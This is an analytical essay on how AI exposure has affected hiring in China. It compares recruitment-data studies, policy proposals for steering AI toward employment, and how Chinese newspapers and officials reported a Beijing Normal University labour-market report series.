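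In the first four months of 2026, 33.2 percent of openings were highly exposed. The researchers classified 26.6 percent of all openings as under pressure of replacement because they also had little need for human strengths. To estimate the effect on hiring, they used September to December 2023 as the baseline and compared exposed occupations with on-site jobs that had the lowest exposure.

| Year | Hiring gap in that year | Cumulative gap |
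|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 30.1% | 10.1% |
| 2026, to April | 16.9% | 15.1% |

These percentages measure how far ads for office jobs have fallen behind ads for on-site jobs, not how many jobs were lost. For example, if office ads fell from 100 to 90 while on-site ads rose from 100 to 120, the gap would be 25 percent, because 90 is 25 percent below 120, although the number of office ads fell by only 10 percent. A boom in delivery work could therefore widen the gap even if AI had no effect. ShanghaiTech also warns that online ads measure new demand and cover manual jobs and small counties poorly. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) raise similar problems with recruitment data in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* and add that firms' ads may not match their real demand for workers.

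Even so, the two studies are consistent. If exposed occupations have fewer openings, each one will attract more applicants and employers can be more selective. Zhang Dandan and colleagues took the extra applications as a sign that AI-related jobs had become more popular, but a shortage of openings would produce the same increase.

ShanghaiTech's results also complicate the advice on digital skills. Hiring shrank most for exposed jobs that paid 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month and for people with one to three years of experience, but grew for exposed jobs that paid more than 12,000 yuan. Across occupations, growth was associated with manual skill and the need to be on site. A course in routine data entry or basic copywriting could therefore prepare people for the jobs that are shrinking fastest. Training that combines digital tools with practical work and judgment would probably be better. Beginners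 would still need practice, which employers used to provide through the simple tasks that models now do.

### Adapting workers or steering the technology

There is no 13th study, so Lai's speeches are the best guide to how his thinking has developed. In April 2025, he returned to the subject of graduates who want well-protected jobs and told students that flexible work with weak protection was growing, as BNU Business School reported in *BNUBS Held a Theoretical Lecture on "Structural Employment Contradictions among College Graduates"* (2025). A year later he came back to AI, which he again expected to polarize employment and worsen structural mismatch, according to BNU Business School's *The 7th Frontier Forum of Labor Economics Was Held Successfully* (2026). He recommended longer schooling, more vocational training, more places in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and more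 learning by doing.

The case for this approach is strong because nobody knows which tasks models will do in ten years, and broad skills remain useful under many outcomes. Workers can also take these skills to a new employer, whereas a rule that protects one job helps only while that job exists. Shweta Ratanpura, who won a bronze medal in graphic design in 2019, said at a discussion during the 2026 WorldSkills competition in Shanghai that AI could do in minutes what had taken a designer between an hour and a week. Guo Jinhui (2026) reported in *当就业遇上AI，劳动力市场迎来哪些改变？* that Ratanpura took a master's degree in human–computer interaction and became an interface designer. The example also shows the limits of training, since few displaced workers can afford another degree.

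In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that AI developers, investors and users should align AI with employment-first policy. "Alignment" usually means making an AI system do what people intend, but Cai extends the term to include choosing designs and uses that create more jobs than they destroy.

Scarce and expensive labor has driven automation in China. The population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128 percent between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57 percent worldwide. But Cai thinks AI weakens the link between labor scarcity and automation. Firms could keep replacing workers out of habit even when plenty of people are looking for jobs, so the direction of the technology becomes more of a choice.

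Cai then argues that raising productivity does not require cutting jobs. Labor productivity is output divided by labor, so a firm can raise it by producing more or better goods with the same staff. AI can also serve aims other than productivity, such as better care for old people. Because workers are the weaker side, Cai wants the government to favor them instead of staying neutral. The proposed rules would have humans decide on hiring and mass layoffs, oblige firms and the government to retrain workers, and require regular assessments of AI's effect on jobs.

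ShanghaiTech's figures give this argument some support. Throughout the period, models could in theory do between about 35 and 42 percent of the work in exposed jobs, while the yearly hiring gap jumped to 30.1 percent and then fell. The researchers attributed the swings to employers, some of whom cut too much in 2025. If so, managers' decisions matter as well as technical ability, and policy can influence those decisions. But the researchers scored the tasks with a single model, GPT-5.5, so the theoretical share does not reflect how much models improved over the period, which may account for part of the jump.

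Other parts of Cai's proposal are weaker. Cai expects better public services to reduce the wages firms have to pay, and so weaken their incentive to automate. The evidence is a comparison of 118 countries, in which government spending takes up a larger share of the economy as incomes rise. This does not show that labor becomes cheaper for firms, and the taxes that pay for the services could make it more expensive. Officials would also struggle to tell in advance which uses of AI will create jobs, since a tool that replaces a clerk may help the firm grow and hire ten other people.

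The two approaches overlap, although the center emphasizes rules for platforms and Cai emphasizes retraining. In October 2026, Cai said that AI's effect on jobs had not yet appeared in macroeconomic data, although recruitment data showed early signs (Qi Ning, *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*, Yicai, 2026). Cai saw this delay as a chance to prepare, partly by extending social protection to people outside standard jobs.

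The same month, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines that combined both approaches. They set out 18 tasks, including AI training for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed; an "employment-friendly" path for adopting AI; and a system for assessing AI's risks to jobs. The training resembles what the center has recommended since 2018. The risk assessment is closer to Cai's proposal, and its effect will depend on whether a poor result can delay or change a company's plans.

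## How Chinese newspapers and officials used the reports

Newspapers have used the center's reports mainly in stories about graduates and regional gaps, and seldom in stories about technology. One article shows how a finding can change when a newspaper reports it. In January 2020, China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, cited the 2019 edition in *理科生的就业春天来了？* ("Has Spring Come for Science Students Looking for Work?"). The news site Huanqiu republished the article.

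### A claim about science graduates

The reporters cited one finding from the edition, that humanities graduates struggled to find work while science and engineering graduates were scarce. The edition attributed this to changes in the "external environment", which had raised the demands on graduates, and to a supply of graduates that had been slow to adjust. The reporters gave no figures and did not explain how the center had measured the shortage.

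They added their own material. Mou Panlong, an electrical engineering student at a campus of Northeastern University, had a video interview one morning and heard that evening that the company wanted to hire him. The Ministry of Education expected 8.74 million graduates in 2020, which was 400,000 more than the year before. The reporters also used the 2019 employment reports of four leading universities:

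| University | What the reporters cited |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 98.1% of graduates placed by the end of October, with software and IT among the main industries |
| Beihang | Average pay of 181,300 yuan a year (about $26,000) and 3.96 job offers per graduate |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 98.35% placed, with the 30 largest employers all in fields such as aerospace, weapons and electronics |
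| Zhejiang | 50.46% of 3,290 visiting employers in manufacturing, IT, or research and technical services |

These figures show that graduates of elite universities did well, but they hardly test the center's claim, because none of them compares humanities graduates with science graduates. Tsinghua's rate covers all its graduates. If one in ten had studied humanities, 81 percent of that group would have found a place even if it included every graduate who didn't find one.

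Placement rates at elite universities also don't represent the rest of the country. *An Empirical Study on Graduates' Employment* (Yue, Xia and Qiu, 2020) surveyed 32 universities in 17 provinces and cities and found a placement rate of 80.1 percent in 2019, 18 percentage points below Tsinghua's. The share of graduates in work had fallen since 2017, while more were waiting for a job or continuing their studies. A proper test would compare humanities and engineering graduates from the same universities.

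The interviews were more balanced than the headline. Lin Jijia, who ran the career center at Beijing Institute of Technology, saw more demand for science and engineering students but thought this might reflect the university's profile. Liu Xiaojie, of the University of Science and Technology Beijing, said that employers in finance and management had begun to recruit engineers, while humanities students had fewer chances to move into other fields. But Liu found that science students had less relevant work experience and were often worse at presenting themselves. A graduate student at Tongji University thought a technical degree made it easier to find a matching job but left fewer kinds of job to choose from.

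The China Youth Daily article left out the subject of the edition. According to the invitation from BNU Business School, the book was about how the labor market adjusts as China opens further to the world economy. It covered globalization, changes in the external economic environment, their impact on the Chinese labor market and the policies needed in response. The article kept the phrase "external environment" but didn't explain it. It also cited unnamed surveys that attributed the shortage of science graduates to changes in society and the growth of new industries.

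The center may have meant trade, foreign competition or something else outside China, but a reader would probably conclude that new technology had caused the shortage. Searches found no fuller summary of the edition, so the claim is not good evidence about technology, even though it concerns engineers.

Lai's 2023 essay also gives a reason to doubt that training more scientists would end the shortage. Lai wrote that many graduates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine avoid competitive firms and take jobs in sheltered parts of the labor market, where the rewards are higher. The list of employers from Beijing Institute of Technology fits this pattern, since state-owned groups dominate aerospace and weapons in China. A private manufacturer may therefore struggle to hire engineers even when universities train plenty of them.

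### Articles by the reports' own authors

Members of the center's network also wrote for newspapers. On March 19, 2019, Workers' Daily, the newspaper of the national trade union federation, gave a full page to three articles based on the 2018 edition. Gao and Meng's article presented the Labor Market Balance Index but did not name the report or the center. It introduced the main result only with the words "according to calculations".

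The newspaper's bylines identified Meng only as a journal editor and Li Chang'an only as a professor at another university, though both were deputy directors of the center. Only Wang Qi and Li Biao mentioned the report on the page. A reader could easily have mistaken the page for three independent assessments that agreed.

Zhang Jing, who edited that page, interviewed Lai and two other labor economists for Workers' Daily in September 2022. The newspaper introduced Lai by his post at the Central Party School and did not mention the reports. Zhang asked whether digital technology was making structural mismatch better or worse. Bao Chunlei thought the technology could make it worse, because the workers it replaced would struggle to move into high-tech jobs. Zeng Xiangquan of Renmin University expected the mismatch to get worse in the short term and then ease as education and training improved.

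The newspaper printed no answer from Lai to that question. On the causes of mismatch, he said that technological progress and industrial upgrading had created many jobs whose requirements applicants could not fully meet, which emphasized missing skills more than lost jobs. He also proposed that the government pay universities more per student in science and engineering to encourage them to expand those programs. This proposal is more specific than the training advice in the launch summaries, but if the argument in Lai's later essay is right, many of the extra graduates might still choose sheltered jobs.

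BNU Business School reported that Zhang attended the launch of the 2023 volume. Zhang Yan, who headed the economics section of Guangming Daily, a national Party newspaper, attended both that launch and the one in 2017. Editors often know the experts they publish, and this is not improper, but it makes publication in these newspapers weak evidence that an outsider judged the research to be good.

### What the headlines stressed

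Searches by title for the 2017, 2018 and 2023 editions found coverage of only the 2018 edition. The table also includes an article on the 2019 edition.

| Edition | Coverage | Emphasis of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None found | – |
| 2018 | Caixin, January 2019 | A more balanced labor market |
| 2018 | Workers' Daily, March 2019 | Balance and full employment |
| 2019 | China Youth Daily, January 2020 | Good prospects for science students |
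| 2023 | None found | – |

None of the headlines stressed job losses or new jobs. The one about science students comes closest to describing a skill shortage. The 2017 edition probably received more coverage than the table shows, because BNU Business School wrote that "a number of news media" reported on the launch, without naming them.

Caixin covered the 2018 edition in two charts and a few paragraphs on the index and the gaps between regions. It listed policies that the report credited with the improvement, including fewer barriers to mobility, better protection for migrant workers and vocational training. It left out the report's finding that skilled workers were scarce while technology threatened some jobs that had once been secure.

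Four months earlier, Caixin had covered the China Development Research Foundation's study of AI under a headline warning of worse structural unemployment. The story also cited a 2016 World Economic Forum estimate that AI could eliminate 7.1 million jobs in 15 large economies by 2020. The difference in coverage probably came from the contents of the two reports rather than a decision to protect the center. The foundation had visited factories that cut their workforce, while the center had a rising index and no estimate of job losses.

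The closest comparison to the 2023 volume is a commentary that Guangming Daily (2023) published in May of that year, seven months before the volume's launch. The commentary presented digital occupations as an opportunity and cited a World Economic Forum forecast that jobs in fields such as data analysis, machine learning and cybersecurity would grow by an average of 30 percent by 2027. It also called for lifelong learning and training in digital skills, so newspaper readers were already familiar with the advice on digital skills that the center later gave.

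By 2026, journalists had newer data. In April, Caixin used the study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhaopin to write about structural mismatch. In July, Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) summarized ShanghaiTech's recruitment study and cited the university as the source. By then, the center's latest volume was more than two years old and predated most of the hiring changes these studies describe.

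### Officials at the launches

The 2017 launch was attended by guests from the labor ministry, the trade union federation, a research institute of the National Development and Reform Commission (the government's planning agency) and the International Labour Organization. BNU Business School reported that the "leaders and experts" praised the report highly, but did not attribute the praise to anyone in particular.

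At the 2018 launch, Yin Jiankun, a deputy head of employment promotion at the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, listed several changes in the labor market. They included the age of workers, help for disabled people and others who have difficulty finding work, and, in BNU Business School's English paraphrase, the "dramatic impact of artificial intelligence". Yin spoke before Meng presented the edition, so the remark was not a response to its findings. It shows that a senior employment official considered AI important in 2018. It is unclear from the paraphrase whether Yin expected AI to remove jobs, create them or both.

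Zhang Wenmiao, an official from the ministry's human resources market department, also spoke before Meng. Zhang said that talent was both scarce and wasted, that employers and workers were both dissatisfied, and that monitoring and early warning needed more attention. Three months later, Li recommended monitoring and early warning in Workers' Daily. The ministry may have taken the idea from the center, or the center from the ministry, or both may have repeated a common view. The order of the speeches is not evidence for any of these, because the book was already written.

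Yin attended again in 2021, but BNU Business School recorded no remarks. Its 2023 notice lists mostly academics as guests and no ministry officials. The ministry may have lost interest, or the organizers may simply have held a smaller event.

The 2021 notice, which the center supplied, credits the series with "great academic reputation and social influence" and with helping government departments make decisions, but it does not name any of those decisions. Some of the experts at these events had also worked on the reports. Li chaired the 2021 discussion, and the 2023 guest list included Li and Su Lifeng, who had presented the 2020 edition.

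Searches found no independent review or criticism of any edition, though some may exist in Chinese journals that are hard to find online. If there are none, nobody outside the center has publicly questioned the choice of indicators for the 2018 index or asked what evidence supports the eight characteristics in the 2023 volume.

### The employment plan of August 2021

In August 2021, the State Council issued an employment plan for the years to 2025. Like the center's 2021 edition, the plan gives priority to employment and supports better protection for people in new forms of employment. The published edition cannot have influenced the plan, because the center launched the edition about four months later. Lai or other members of the center could have advised the plan's drafters in private, though there is no public record of this.

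A simpler explanation for the similar wording is that both documents repeat older policy. Jin Weigang wrote in *就业渠道宽 创业天地广* that the Party leadership made employment-first a national strategy after its 18th congress in 2012. The *2017年海外情勢報告* from Japan's labor ministry (MHLW) summarizes two Chinese policy documents from early 2017, an employment plan with numerical targets and an April document supporting new forms of employment, start-ups and training. The 2021 edition's advice to promote "mass entrepreneurship and innovation" uses a government slogan.

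The center's researchers also cited government documents openly. In Workers' Daily, Li cited the 2017 employment plan twice, on reducing poverty through work and on helping rural workers find jobs elsewhere. He took the goal of "higher-quality and fuller employment" from the Party's 2017 congress. In these cases, the researchers clearly adopted the government's wording.

The reports may still have influenced policy. Officials attended the launches, and a report can strengthen support for an existing policy. But to show that the center changed a policy, a researcher would need a proposal that the center made first and that was so specific that others were unlikely to have reached it independently. Lai's idea of raising per-student funding for science and engineering would be a better test than the employment-first policy. The researcher would have to establish whether anyone had proposed it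 earlier, whether the government adopted it, and whether the officials who drafted the change had used Lai's work.
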